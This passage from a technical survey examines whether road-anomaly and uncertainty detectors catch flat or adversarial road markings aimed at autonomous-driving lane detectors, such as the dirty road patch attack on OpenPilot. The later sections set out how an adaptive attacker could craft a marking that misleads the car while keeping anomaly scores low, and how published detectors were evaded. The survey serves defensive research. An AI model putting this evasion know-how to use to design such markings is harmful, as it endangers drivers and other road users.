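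Ramos and colleagues combined the same two kinds of information to find obstacles. They trained a network to label free road, unexpected obstacles and background, then merged its detections with the stereo method's. They tested the combinations on *Lost and Found*, which they say deliberately includes "unusual drawings on the road surface".

| Detector | Obstacles found | False detections per image |
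|---|---|---|
| Appearance only | 73.8% | 0.103 |
| Stereo only | 55.4% | 0.573 |
| Both must agree | 42.1% | 0.009 |
| Either is enough | 84.1% | 0.669 |

Requiring the appearance network and the stereo method to agree removed more than 90% of the network's false detections. The discarded detections, about one for every eleven images, were pieces of free road that looked like obstacles but that the stereo method did not confirm. A detector for markings would need to keep these detections. Ramos and colleagues do not say how many of them were drawings, and they had trained the network on a variety of ordinary road markings to make it more robust to such markings.

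The same results show a danger in treating unconfirmed detections as flat. The appearance network found 73.8% of the obstacles, but the two detectors agreed on only 42.1%. The stereo detector therefore failed to confirm roughly three in ten real obstacles that the appearance network had found. A system that treated all of these as flat markings might let the car drive into a piece of wood.

A safer rule would require positive evidence that a region is flat, such as a horizontal plane that fits both images clearly better than an upright one. This evidence is weaker at long distances, since a 5 cm object 40 m ahead changes the disparity by only half a pixel. Large markings are easier to check, because a dirty road patch covers thousands of pixels that should all lie in one plane.

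If an unusual pattern is flat, the car doesn't have to brake for it, but it could rely less on the lane lines it detects nearby. This makes a false alarm less disruptive, though wet leaves, fresh tar and children's chalk drawings could all cause one because they are also unusual and flat. A false lane line is flat too, but it would trigger no alarm unless the appearance detector found something unusual about a plain white line.

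## Does a flat marking register as anomalous?

Nobody seems to have published a test of a road-anomaly detector on stickers, graffiti, unusual painted symbols, repair patches or road art. The evidence on flat patterns comes from experiments with other aims, such as counts of false alarms on rough roads, and from example images that happen to contain chalk, shade or a manhole. No attacker designed these patterns, so they show how detectors respond to odd appearance alone. The detectors that respond most to flat patterns also tend to respond to plain road, and several newer methods suppress both responses.

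### Unfamiliar road surfaces

RoadObstacle21 scores only the road area, so a region that a detector wrongly flags is mostly drivable surface. The number of such regions roughly measures how strongly a detector responds to flat things. The table gives some of the counts Chan and colleagues published for the dataset's 327 images, which contain 388 obstacles. They used the benchmark's default thresholds and discarded regions smaller than 50 pixels. An obstacle counts as found here if its adjusted overlap with the prediction exceeds 0.25.

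| Method | Obstacles found | False regions | False regions per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned embedding density | 243 | 10,972 | 33.6 |
| Maximum softmax | 133 | 1,494 | 4.6 |
| Image resynthesis | 102 | 743 | 2.3 |
| Road inpainting | 309 | 580 | 1.8 |
| SynBoost | 255 | 352 | 1.1 |
| Maximised entropy | 252 | 151 | 0.5 |

Learned embedding density found nearly as many obstacles as maximised entropy but raised 73 times as many false alarms. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* reports that statistical methods in general share this weakness, treating new road textures as anomalies. When only the road was scored, the density method's AP fell from 71.7 on Fishyscapes Lost & Found to 2.3 on the researchers' own daylight images, and its FPR95 rose from 6.7% to 27.8%.

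So a surface with no object on it can raise an anomaly score, but a marking must also stand out from the road around it. On gravel, this detector may already flag dozens of regions, so flagging a marking as well would give the car no useful information. Familiar asphalt is more promising because the detector leaves most of it unflagged, and a strange pattern might be the only thing above the threshold.

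The results for road inpainting also vary with the surface. Chan and colleagues break them down by scene and report an AuPRC of 93.5 on grey asphalt, 29.4 where the sun reflects off the road, and 21.0 on a cracked road. The scenes contain different obstacles, so the surface may not explain the whole difference. Still, cracks and glare would produce such a drop if they raised the anomaly score, and the stains on a dirty road patch might raise it too.

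Some detectors, such as Munawar and Creusot's, use previous video frames to predict what normal road should look like, then compare the current road with that prediction. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* argues that this method would raise false alarms whenever the car reached a new road texture. Both the near edge of a dirty road patch and the edge of any ordinary repair are changes in texture. The alarm might also fade as the car drove along a 36 m patch, because the previous frames would by then show the stained surface.

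### Chalk, manholes and stripes

In one image from Lis and colleagues, the small-patch autoencoder, which is sensitive to edges, detected zebras very well. Lane lines and pedestrian crossings have the same sharp contrast between light and dark, so the autoencoder would probably flag both real and false lines.

The closest thing to a direct test is a single picture in *A Novel Multi-layer Framework for Tiny Obstacle Discovery* (2019) of a distant toy car on a chalk-marked street. The detector found the toy car and did not flag the ground textures or the shade of the trees. Its detection rate was 85% at a false positive rate of 2%, so it did not simply flag very little. However, it was trained specifically to find obstacles, and one picture chosen as an illustration is weak evidence about chalk in general.

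*Random Walk on Pixel Manifolds for Anomaly Segmentation of Complex Driving Scenes* (Zeng, 2024) shows a less consistent response. In one image, RbA, the "rejected by all" score, flagged some harmless parts of the road but missed parts of a manhole region that the annotators had labelled anomalous. A post-processing step removed both errors. The description does not specify whether the manhole was open. If it was covered, RbA missed part of a flat feature, but if it was an open shaft, the miss is little evidence about markings. In either case, the false alarms show that RbA does not treat all drivable surface as normal.

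*AD4AD* (2026) compares general visual anomaly detectors on driving scenes. The best of them, Dinomaly, produced few false responses in normal areas, but it repeatedly failed on very small or distant anomalies and on scenes with curved roads, where its anomaly map could be wrong. Both failures could matter for markings, because a flat pattern far ahead covers only a few rows of pixels, and lane attacks may well take place on bends.

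Networks that detect other things on the road do mistake flat patterns for their targets. *Navigation-Oriented Scene Understanding for Robotic Autonomy* (2021) describes a network that segments images by how drivable each area is. Discussing its failures, the researchers suggest adding depth information to help it tell manholes, shadows and lane markings from real hazards.

Pavement inspection gives clearer examples. The model in *Pixel-Level Pavement Distress Assessment Using Instance Segmentation* (2026) misclassified painted markings and oil stains as cracks because they were elongated or had high contrast. Scenes with manhole covers were also ambiguous. *Crack-pot* (2018), an older crack and pothole detector, handled shadows well but raised false alarms on repair patches because their texture differed too much from the surrounding road.

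These inspection networks learned from labelled damage, so they had to use surface texture. Their mistakes show that paint, stains and repairs can produce a strong response in a network trained to detect such detail. Training a segmentation network discourages this sensitivity, because the network must label all of these patterns "road". If an anomaly detector built on it misses a nearby marking, the cause may be this training more than the camera. At longer distances the camera may also contribute, since faint stains shrink to a few pixels.

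### The same patch in two places

A network's response to a pattern also depends on where the pattern lies. In *Self-Supervised Likelihood Estimation with Energy Guidance for Anomaly Segmentation in Urban Scenes*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) pasted the same patch of normal pixels at different positions in a street image and measured the entropy inside it with DeepLabv3+, a common segmentation network. The spread of entropy values changed with the position, which they attribute to the network classifying each pixel partly from its surroundings.

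The experiment was digital, and the result is an illustration rather than a statistic over many images. It suggests that a marking's anomaly score depends on its surroundings. A white strip might score low beside a row of similar strips and higher in the middle of an empty junction. A test on one stretch of road would therefore be weak evidence about another.

Tu and colleagues used this dependence on context to train a detector, called SLEEG, without any photographs of unknown objects. They cut pieces out of other Cityscapes images, trimmed them to irregular polygons and pasted them at random into each training image, with ten pieces in their preferred setting. The detector learned to give the pasted pixels higher scores than the rest. Some pasted pixels fit their new place perfectly well, such as asphalt that lands on asphalt, and training on these would teach the detector to flag normal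 road. The method removes them by looking for the threshold

η* = arg min_η ( Var[A | A ≥ η] + Var[A | A < η] ),

where A is the detector's current anomaly score for each pasted pixel. This splits the pasted pixels into two groups with similar scores inside each group. Only the pixels at or above η* count as anomalies, and training ignores the others.

Suppose a piece showing half a parked car and the asphalt beside it is placed in the middle of a lane. The car pixels score 0.8 to 0.9 and the asphalt pixels 0.1 to 0.2 (invented numbers). The threshold falls between these ranges, so the detector trains on only the car pixels from the piece. On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the filtering step raised AP from 61.9 to 70.9.

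SLEEG could handle markings better than outlier exposure with COCO objects, because the pieces it pastes come from streets and some must put lane paint, stains or shadows in the wrong place. The detector learns to flag a misplaced lane line only if the line clashes enough with its new surroundings to land in the upper group, since training ignores the lower group. A dirty road patch is road-like material on a road, so it would tend to resemble the ignored asphalt. The published scores cover only objects, so it is unknown whether SLEEG flags any misplaced paint.

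Square pieces gave worse results than irregular ones, with an AP of 62.5 even after filtering. Tu and colleagues explain that the detector tends to learn a useless cue about shape. A preference for straight-sided regions doesn't help detect lost cargo, but it might help detect a rectangular marking such as a vinyl sheet or a dirty road patch.

### Training detectors to ignore the road

Several methods improve their benchmark results by suppressing responses to the road surface. In *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, added noise and blur make the discrepancy network less sensitive to fine texture, which helped on rough roads. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where the roads are mostly smooth, leaving out the blur raised AP on the test images from 84.8 to 86.0, and leaving out the noise instead raised it to 85.0. The paper describes this as giving up some accuracy on well-paved roads to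 cope with rougher ones.

*Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection* (2022) goes further by using distance. In images from the *Lost and Found* camera, a 10 cm stain 7 m ahead and a 50 cm box 35 m ahead are both about 33 pixels wide. The method tells them apart with a map of the scene's perspective, and it trains on artificial obstacles whose size in the image suits their distance. On RoadObstacle21, this greatly reduced false alarms near the car and slightly increased the number of obstacles found. It works partly by ignoring small irregularities on the nearby road. If the individual stains on a dirty road patch are small, they resemble the marks the detector learns to ignore, although the whole patch is far larger than any obstacle in the lane.

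Mask2Anomaly keeps a pixel's anomaly score only where a mask for road or for a countable thing, such as a car, covers the pixel, and sets the score to zero elsewhere. The mask must have a class probability above 0.95 and a value above 0.5 at that pixel. The method uses this filter because, according to *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023), which introduced it, unknown objects in driving scenes usually end up in masks for countable things and often lie on the road.

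If a road mask has a class probability of 0.97 and no other mask responds to the marking, a marking that lowers the mask value to 0.6 gets an anomaly score of 1 − 0.97 × 0.6 = 0.42, which the filter keeps. A stranger marking that lowers the value to 0.4 gets a higher score of 0.61 before filtering, but the filter sets it to zero because the road mask no longer covers the pixel. The filter makes sense for lost cargo, which another mask would normally cover.

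These steps give more reason to suspect that methods become less sensitive to adversarial markings as they improve on the benchmarks. This is still an inference, because the published results cover only objects and ordinary surfaces. It could be wrong, since fewer false alarms on ordinary road would allow a lower detection threshold, which a weak response to a marking might exceed.

A fairly simple experiment would test it. Researchers could photograph the same stretches of road with and without stickers, chalk drawings, painted symbols and repair patches, at several distances and positions in the lane. For each detector, they would choose a threshold t at which it flags 1% of the pixels on the unmarked road. The response to a marking is then

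Δ = P(s > t | marking present) − P(s > t | marking absent),

measured over the same pixels in both photographs. A detector that flags 1% of those pixels beforehand and 40% afterwards has a Δ of 39 percentage points.

Comparing Δ with each detector's AuPRC on RoadObstacle21 would show whether better benchmark results go with weaker responses to markings. But old and new detectors differ in many other ways, so running the same detector with and without one component, such as the noise, the perspective map or the final filter, would be more informative. If adding a component raised the AuPRC and lowered Δ, that would show a real conflict between doing well on the benchmark and responding to markings.

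### Expected responses by type of detector

The middle column lists published observations on flat surfaces or related patterns, none of which come from a controlled test of markings. The right-hand column is inferred from how each detector works.

| Detector family | Measured or observed | Inferred response to a flat marking |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability and entropy | 4.6 false regions per RoadObstacle21 image for maximum softmax; entropy of a pasted patch varies with position | Low if the network confidently labels the marking "road"; otherwise depends on the surroundings |
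| Raw logits and energy | No specific result for flat patterns | May rise for stains that weaken the evidence for "road"; low for a white line |
| Feature density | 33.6 false regions per RoadObstacle21 image; new road textures treated as anomalies | Possibly high for strange patterns on familiar asphalt; hard to tell from false alarms elsewhere |
| Outlier exposure with objects | 0.5 false regions per image for maximised entropy | Low for stains and sunlight; possibly higher for hard-edged, colourful squares |
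| SLEEG, trained on misplaced street content | Good AP for objects; no result for markings | Possibly high for paint in an implausible place; low for road-like stains |
| Mask-based scores | RbA flagged some plain road and missed parts of a manhole region in one image | Usually low, because the road mask covers the marking; Mask2Anomaly's filter may erase a strong response |
| Small-patch autoencoder | Responds to edges and detected zebras very well | High along sharp edges, including those of real lane lines |
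| Resynthesis or inpainting with a discrepancy network | Flagged a dark sky; road inpainting did much worse on cracked and sunlit roads than on grey asphalt | Low for faint stains and long lines; possibly high for a small, bright square |
| Obstacle detector in *Tiny Obstacle Discovery* | Did not flag ground textures or tree shade on a chalk-marked street | Low |
| Stereo height | One false obstacle from a horizontal shadow and misaligned cameras | None, apart from measurement errors |

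## Do anomaly and uncertainty scores catch adversarial patches?

An adversarial pattern makes a network err, whereas chalk, leaves and cracks only look unusual. The error can leave traces in the network's output, so a score might respond to an attack even if it doesn't respond to ordinary stains. Several research groups have tested this with attacks that targeted a segmentation or lane network but didn't try to evade detection. The scores usually detected attacks that altered a whole image. Evidence on patches is more limited, but in one test with the dirty road patch, the lane detector's confidence fell as the car approached.

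### Redrawing an attacked scene

Lis and colleagues tested image resynthesis, their method of redrawing a scene from its label map, against two attacks on segmentation networks, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) and Houdini. Both attacks make small changes to pixels across the whole image until the network produces a label map of the attacker's choice. In half of the tests, the target label map gave every pixel the same randomly chosen class. In the other half, it shifted each pixel's class by a fixed number of places in the class list, which might turn all road into sidewalk and all sidewalk into building.

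To detect an attack, the method redraws the scene and compares the edges in the two pictures. It divides each picture into small cells and records the directions of the edges in each cell, a summary known as a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). The distance between the two summaries is

d = ‖HOG(x) − HOG(r)‖₂,

where x is the camera image and r is the redrawn one. A logistic regression then converts d into a probability that somebody attacked the image. This simple comparison replaces the discrepancy network that the method uses to find objects.

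Lis and colleagues fitted the regression on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest, with an attacked copy of every clean image. The AUROC was 98 to 100% on Cityscapes and 90 to 100% on BDD100K, another driving dataset. The generator was trained only on Cityscapes, which may partly explain the lower figures on BDD100K.

These results are weak evidence about road markings because the attacks corrupt the entire label map. If the network labels every pixel "sky", the generator draws only sky, and almost every cell differs from the camera image. A dirty road patch that the network correctly labels "road" leaves the label map intact, so d would hardly change.

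### Comparing overlapping crops

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, had already proposed a check that needs no redrawing. Since a segmentation network judges each pixel partly by its surroundings, an attack optimised on the whole image may fail when the network sees only part of the picture. The check has four steps:

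1. Cut two overlapping squares out of the image, each 512 pixels wide and offset from each other by 32 to 64 pixels in both directions.
2. Run the segmentation network on each square separately.
3. Measure how well the two label maps agree where the squares overlap, using mean intersection over union.
4. Repeat this for K pairs and average the results. If the average is below a threshold set on clean images, report an attack.

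Against the Houdini attack on Cityscapes, the crop check had an AUROC of 92 to 97% with one pair of squares per image and 100% with five or more. Lis and colleagues repeated the check on their own attacked images. Over eight tests on each dataset, it averaged 97.6% on Cityscapes and 98.3% on BDD100K, while their redrawing method averaged 99.5% and 96.9%. The two methods are about equally accurate, but the crop check is slower because it compares 50 pairs of squares per image.

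The crops can also produce a map of where the network contradicts itself. If V_m[j] is the share of crops in which pixel m gets class j, the disagreement at that pixel is

H(m) = −Σ_j V_m[j] log V_m[j].

H is 0.67 if three of five crops label a pixel "road" and two label it "sidewalk", and zero if all five agree. On clean images, Xiao and colleagues found high values of H mainly along object boundaries. They show maps of H only as examples, and their AUROC figures are for decisions about whole images.

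An adversarial road marking may not cause much disagreement between crops, because it has to keep misleading the model as the car moves. With the same assumed camera as in earlier examples, a point on the road 10 m ahead moves down the image by about 31 rows when the car drives one metre. This shift is close to the smallest offset between two crops, and the dirty road patch keeps misleading the lane detector through many such shifts. Driving forward is only roughly comparable to cropping, because cropping also removes some of the surroundings.

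Xiao and colleagues found that blurring detected these attacks about as well as cropping did. Their detector blurs the image and compares the label maps before and after, since blur destroys the attacker's small pixel changes. The dirty road patch is much more robust. In tests by Sato and colleagues, blur mild enough to allow normal driving hardly affected it, so a detector that relies on attacks being fragile would probably miss it.

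Xiao and colleagues also found that attacked images rarely misled a second network, even one with the same design trained from different starting values. Each image had caused the original network to assign the attacker's labels to at least 96% of the pixels. This supports the earlier inference that a marking aimed at a lane detector would probably not cause errors in a separate segmentation network.

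### Averaging uncertainty over the image

Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, used a signal that takes much less computation, the class probabilities from a single run of the network. For each image, they averaged three measures over all pixels: the entropy, 1 minus the top probability, and how close the probabilities of the two most likely classes are. They also included the mean probability of each class, for a total of 22 numbers per Cityscapes image.

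Their simplest detector only puts a threshold on the mean entropy. Two others are trained only on clean images and flag outliers. A fourth, a logistic regression, is trained on both clean and attacked images, but the training attack differs from the one used in the test. The attacker could have full access to the segmentation network but not to the detector.

Some results come from DeepLabv3+ on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs of people, animals, vehicles and indoor objects. Every attack in the table changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. An untargeted attack is designed to produce any wrong class, while a targeted one is designed to produce the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

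| Attack | Mislabelled pixels | AUROC, mean entropy | AUROC, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, one step | 17.9% | 73.1% | 75.9% |
| Targeted, one step | 19.7% | 84.6% | 91.6% |
| Untargeted, repeated steps | 74.9% | 49.5% | 86.2% |
| Targeted, repeated steps | 82.5% | 97.6% | 99.9% |

The iterative untargeted attack made the network mislabel three quarters of the pixels, yet mean entropy detected it no better than chance. With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, mean entropy caught only 6.2% of attacked ones. Maag and Fischer explain that this attack produces a few large regions, each with a confident wrong label, and only the borders between them have high entropy. On Cityscapes, an attacked image can therefore have lower mean entropy than the clean image.

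A detector can use an unusually low average score as a warning, and the logistic regression may have learned to do so. An anomaly segmenter normally flags only high scores, so it would mark thin lines along the borders and leave the large mislabelled regions unmarked. The result confirms on real networks that a confident error gets a low anomaly score, although the attack covered the whole image.

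*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) extended the work to five networks and more attacks, all on Cityscapes. Two of the networks were transformers, a newer design that relates distant parts of an image. The study also added a small network that takes the whole entropy map as input instead of its average.

The best detection accuracy, averaged over attacks and networks, was 89.36%. Guessing would score 50%, because the measure gives clean and attacked images equal weight. The figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best threshold for each test, whereas in a car the threshold would have to be set in advance. Untargeted attacks with repeated steps were again hard to detect on DeepLabv3+. Attacks on the transformers were often less effective, but they were also harder to detect.

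The most relevant attacks in this study remove one class from the label map, for example by relabeling every pedestrian as street. Most labels stay correct, as they would with an adversarial marking. On DeepLabv3+, the AUROC for these attacks was 80 to 100%, so averaged uncertainty can reveal an attack that changes only a small part of the output. However, Maag and colleagues did not test patches, and these attacks altered pixels across the whole image, which could leave traces far from the pedestrians.

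False alarms would also be a problem in a moving car. The study reports how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of clean images. At 20 frames per second, that rate would cause about one false alarm per second if the errors were independent.

### Entropy at the edge of a patch

In the 2023 study, Maag and Fischer tested a patch attack on two segmentation networks, DDRNet and BiSeNet. The attack is based on the method of Nesti and colleagues, which optimises a pattern to work from many viewpoints. They trained the logistic regression on attacked images made for DeepLabv3+ when testing DDRNet, and on those made for HRNet when testing BiSeNet.

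Maag and Fischer show the patch detection scores only in a plot. In an early version of the paper, which names DeepLabv3+ and HRNet as the attacked networks, they describe the results as similar to those for the untargeted attack with repeated steps. The detectors differed widely, and the logistic regression did very well. A threshold on the mean entropy therefore seems insufficient to recognise the patch.

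The entropy maps in that version also differ by network. On DeepLabv3+, the patch raised uncertainty in general, especially along its boundary. On HRNet, the patch affected the labels more strongly, and this stronger effect was also visible in the entropy map.

High entropy at the boundary would help an anomaly segmenter find the patch, but the mask might only outline the patch instead of covering it. The boundary may also be easier to detect in a digital test than on a road, because a printed sheet has a softer edge in the camera image than a pasted rectangle.

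Averaging an uncertainty score over the whole image makes small patches harder to detect. A colourful square one metre wide and 15 m ahead covers about 1,800 pixels, or 0.09% of the *Lost and Found* image. Suppose, for illustration, that a clean image has a mean entropy of 0.05 and the square raises the entropy of its own pixels to 0.60. The image's mean rises only to 0.0505, which is probably less than the normal difference between two streets. A pixel-level detector with a threshold of 0.30 would still flag the whole square. A method that misses a small patch at the image level may therefore still detect it at the pixel level.

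*Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) measured detection at the image and pixel levels, using the Mahalanobis distance of the network's features. It tested whole-image perturbations and universal patches, which are single patterns meant to work on any image. In a whole-image test on FCN, an older segmentation network, the attack caused the network to misclassify 91% of the pixels, and the pixel-level AUROC for detection was 0.90.

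A local score could flag either the patch or the errors it causes. Maag and Fischer note that these errors can cover a much larger region than the patch. An uncertainty map may then highlight the wrong labels, while a map of unusual features may highlight the patch. A car could use either map as a warning, but only the second would show where the marking is.

### Lane confidence near a dirty road patch

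The most direct evidence about road markings comes from Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*. They placed dirty road patches in front of OpenPilot and tracked the lane detector's own confidence score. The score dropped significantly as the car approached the patch, but stayed fairly stable on unmodified roads and under noise that did not mislead the system. They plot the drop but do not give a number for it.

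The result is encouraging because the score fell when the pattern harmed the lane detector, not whenever the pattern was unfamiliar, and harm is what a safety monitor needs to detect. The result also shows that an attack on a lane detector does not always produce a confident error. A false white line might still produce one, but Jiao and colleagues tested only the dirty road patch.

The original OpenPilot software already used the confidence score, but this did not stop the attack. It steered along a weighted average of three curves: the left lane line, the right lane line and a path predicted directly by the network. When confidence in the lane lines fell, it gave the predicted path more weight. The patch had bent that path too, so the car still drifted out of its lane.

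Jiao and colleagues therefore measured the uncertainty of each point on the lane lines. One part, the data uncertainty, is a spread that the network predicts along with the point's position. For the other part, the model uncertainty, they ran the network T = 20 times with a random 20% of its units switched off and calculated how much the predicted position μ varied:

σ²_model = (1/T) Σ_t (μ_t − μ̄)²,

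σ²_total = σ²_model + σ²_data.

The uncertainty was relatively large near the patch, in line with the drop in confidence. It also increased with distance, even on ordinary roads. When confidence fell below a threshold, the system changed how it steered:

1. It took the most confident prediction from the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds.
2. It moved both lane lines inwards by their uncertainty σ_total, which left a narrow, roughly triangular area where driving should be safe.
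3. It calculated a cautious path between the new lines, giving more weight to the less uncertain one.
4. It mixed this path with the original one according to the confidence c:

path = (1 − c) · cautious path + c · original path.

5. It braked if the car was going too fast, and the controller chose a steering angle that took the narrowed lane lines into account.

In an invented example where the confidence c is 0.3, the original path leads 1 m to the left and the cautious path leads 0.2 m to the left, so the car aims for a point 0.44 m to the left. Lower confidence reduces the attack's effect on the steering.

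In the LGSVL driving simulator, the patches pushed the car 0.8 to 1.2 m sideways with the original system and 0.1 to 0.4 m with the modified one. The reduction ranged from 55 to 91%, depending on where the patch was and how much of it the attacker could alter. Braking may account for part of this, because a slower car has more time to correct its course. In a separate test on recorded highway images, where the speed was fixed at 20 m/s, the modified system still reduced the deviation by about 67%, from more than 1.5 m with the original system.

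The experiments were digital, and the attacker optimised the patch against the original OpenPilot without trying to keep the system's confidence high. Jiao and colleagues do not report how often ordinary repairs, stains or worn lane lines would lower the confidence enough to trigger the brakes. The confidence score also does not show where the marking is, although the car can steer more cautiously without knowing this.

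These results support monitoring the network under attack. The lane detector's confidence fell because the patch disturbed that network, so the experiment doesn't show whether a separate anomaly segmenter could find the patch from its appearance.

### Training a detector on local attacks

In *Triggering Failures*, Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021) used attacks to train an anomaly detector called ObsNet. ObsNet is an observer network that runs beside an unchanged segmentation network and predicts where that network is wrong. According to the paper's supplement, ObsNet starts with a copy of the segmentation network's weights.

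A well-trained segmentation network makes few errors on its training images, so the observer has little to learn from. Besnier and colleagues created more errors with local adversarial attacks, which perturb part of an image until the segmentation network fails there. The observer learned to recognise those failures. At test time, its main task was to find unknown objects. Besnier and colleagues report top results for speed and accuracy against ten other methods on three datasets.

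Training the observer on local attacks helped it detect unknown objects, which suggests that the two can affect a network in similar ways. The proposal to use anomaly detectors against markings depends on the reverse, that a detector built for objects also responds to attacks. ObsNet makes this more plausible, but its rankings on unknown objects don't show how it would score a marking.

The attacks may also contribute less than the observer design. *Triggering Failures* introduced both together, and *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023) later compared ObsNet with and without the local attacks. On two datasets, adding them changed each detection score by at most 2.2 percentage points. Training images from Robusta, the 2023 paper's generator, changed one score by 9.2 points.

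ObsNet should be a better candidate than most detectors for catching a patch that disturbs segmentation, because it was trained on local attacks to predict the segmentation network's errors. That training is a drawback when a marking disturbs only the lane detector. If the segmentation network correctly labels a dirty road patch "road", there is no error to predict, and a low score is the correct output. An observer trained on the lane detector's failures would be closer to the confidence signal that Jiao and colleagues used.

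### The experiments side by side

All the attacks in the table were digital. "Image" means that the detector made one decision for the whole picture.

| Study | Attack | Region attacked | Level of decision | Result | Attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lis and colleagues | DAG and Houdini | Whole image | Image | AUROC 90–100% | Segmentation network only |
| Xiao and colleagues | DAG and Houdini | Whole image | Image | AUROC 100% on Cityscapes with five or more pairs of crops | Segmentation network; a further test gave the attacker the detector too |
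| Maag and Fischer | Untargeted, repeated steps, on Pascal VOC | Whole image | Image | AUROC 50–70% for mean entropy, 75–93% for logistic regression | Segmentation network only |
| Maag and Fischer | Patch made with the method of Nesti and colleagues | One rectangle | Image | Large differences between detectors; logistic regression did very well | Segmentation network only |
| Maag and colleagues | Several, including removal of a class | Whole image | Image | Mean best accuracy 89.36% | Segmentation network only |
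| *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* | Perturbation that misclassified 91% of pixels | Whole image | Local | AUROC 0.90 on FCN | Segmentation network |
| Jiao and colleagues | Dirty road patch | Part of the road | Image for confidence, lane point for uncertainty | Sideways deviation 55–91% smaller in the simulator | Lane centering system, without the added defence |

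## Can an attacker design a marking that stays in-distribution?

Most attackers in experiments so far ignored the anomaly detector. An adaptive attacker knows about it and designs a marking that misleads the car while keeping the anomaly score low. This may take no extra effort for a false lane line, because a detector that accepts real lane lines will tend to accept a false one with the same colour, width and edges. In tests by Sato and colleagues, drawn lines sent the car out of its lane in up to 53.75% of scenarios. It is less clear whether an attacker can also hide stronger markings, and whether any detector could prevent this.

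### The attacker's problem

In general form, the attacker looks for the pattern m that solves

maximise E_v[ L(I_v(m)) ] over m ∈ P, subject to A(I_v(m)) ≤ a for every view v.

P is the set of patterns someone could print and lay on a road without arousing suspicion. I_v(m) is the camera image of marking m from view v, where v specifies the distance, angle and lighting. L measures the perception error, such as how far the planned path bends, and E_v averages this error over the views. A is the share of the marking's pixels whose anomaly score exceeds the threshold, and a is the largest share that raises no alarm.

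A marking may be able to mislead the lane detector without raising the anomaly score, because the attacker can adjust so many parts of it. A patch 36 m long and 5.4 m wide contains about 78,000 squares, each 5 cm wide. Even if half must keep the base colour, the attacker can set the brightness of about 39,000. One combination of small changes misleads the lane detector most, and another raises the anomaly score most. If the angle between these combinations, treated as vectors, is θ, the attacker can remove the part of the first that raises the score and keep a share sin θ of its misleading effect. At 60 degrees, that share is 87%.

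This calculation holds only for small changes, and the real angle is unknown. But two unrelated directions in a 39,000-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the attacker would lose very little. Patches fail to transfer between segmentation networks, which suggests that different networks respond to largely unrelated changes. The attacker would probably find it harder to keep an anomaly score low if it were computed from the lane detector's own features, because the pattern has to disturb those features to work.

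Each constraint also costs the attacker something. Sato and colleagues never measured an anomaly score, but their results show the cost of several other constraints:

- **Faintness:** Making the stains about a quarter as strong lowered the success rate by only 2.5 percentage points.
- **A moving camera:** A patch designed for random views of a single frame succeeded in 50% of cases at a length of 36 m and never at 12 m. When the design process simulated how the car's drift would change later frames, the rates were 100% and 66.25%.
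- **Imprecise position:** The success rate stayed at 95% or more when the car was on average 1 m away from where the design assumed it would be.
- **Smaller pieces:** Dividing the patch into eight separate pieces still allowed a success rate of up to 93.8%.

Most of these constraints weakened the attack only slightly once the design took them into account, so a limit on the anomaly score might not weaken it much either. Length was the exception, because a short patch leaves less room to satisfy all the constraints at once.

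### Three routes to a low score

An attacker can limit the pattern to what roads normally look like, as the dirty road patch does by using grey stains and preserving the lane lines. In a survey of 100 people, Sato and colleagues showed the driver's view 2.5 seconds before the attack would succeed. With the two fainter settings, fewer than 15% of participants chose to take over the steering, about the same as for a clean road patch. This approach has therefore been tested on road scenes, but with human judges rather than an anomaly detector.

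An attacker can also optimise the pattern directly against the detector's score by adding that score to the design program's objective. This requires access to the detector or a good imitation of it. Somebody may already have done this to a road anomaly segmenter such as RbA or PixOOD, but the evidence below comes from related tasks, mainly classifying small photographs and inspecting industrial parts.

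The attacker can also use a generative model, a network that produces realistic pictures, and search its outputs for one that causes an error. Every candidate then looks natural. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) used this method to make patches that hide people from object detectors. The patches resemble ordinary pictures, for instance of animals. A road anomaly detector is meant to flag animals, so a realistic picture of a dog on the asphalt would be a poor choice. The attacker would need a generative model of road surfaces, which the paper did not test.

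A pattern optimised against the anomaly score may look nothing like a road and get a low score only because the detector is flawed, so a better detector could still catch it. But a marking that truly resembles ordinary repairs or paint is actually in-distribution, so no measure of unfamiliarity, however accurate, can separate it from harmless markings.

### The record of broken detectors

Most detectors for adversarial images that other researchers have attacked adaptively have failed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten of the image-classifier detectors they examined by writing a new attack objective for each. One of the hardest to defeat measured uncertainty by switching off random units of the network, as Jiao and colleagues do for lane lines. Evading it took larger changes to the image.

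A common response was that developers should attack their own defences before publishing them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences whose developers had tried to do so, and showed that all 13 could be circumvented. The developers' own attacks had been too weak or had targeted the wrong part of the system. A good result against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to defeat that particular defence, is therefore convincing only if the attack was thorough.

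Fooling a classifier and its detector together is harder than fooling either one alone. An attack that adds the two goals into a single objective may make progress on one but not the other. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2022) addresses this by pursuing one goal using only changes that don't undo progress on the other. The sin θ calculation is based on the same geometric idea. The method defeated four detectors that had withstood earlier attacks, reducing the classifier's accuracy to 0% with a detection rate of 0%.

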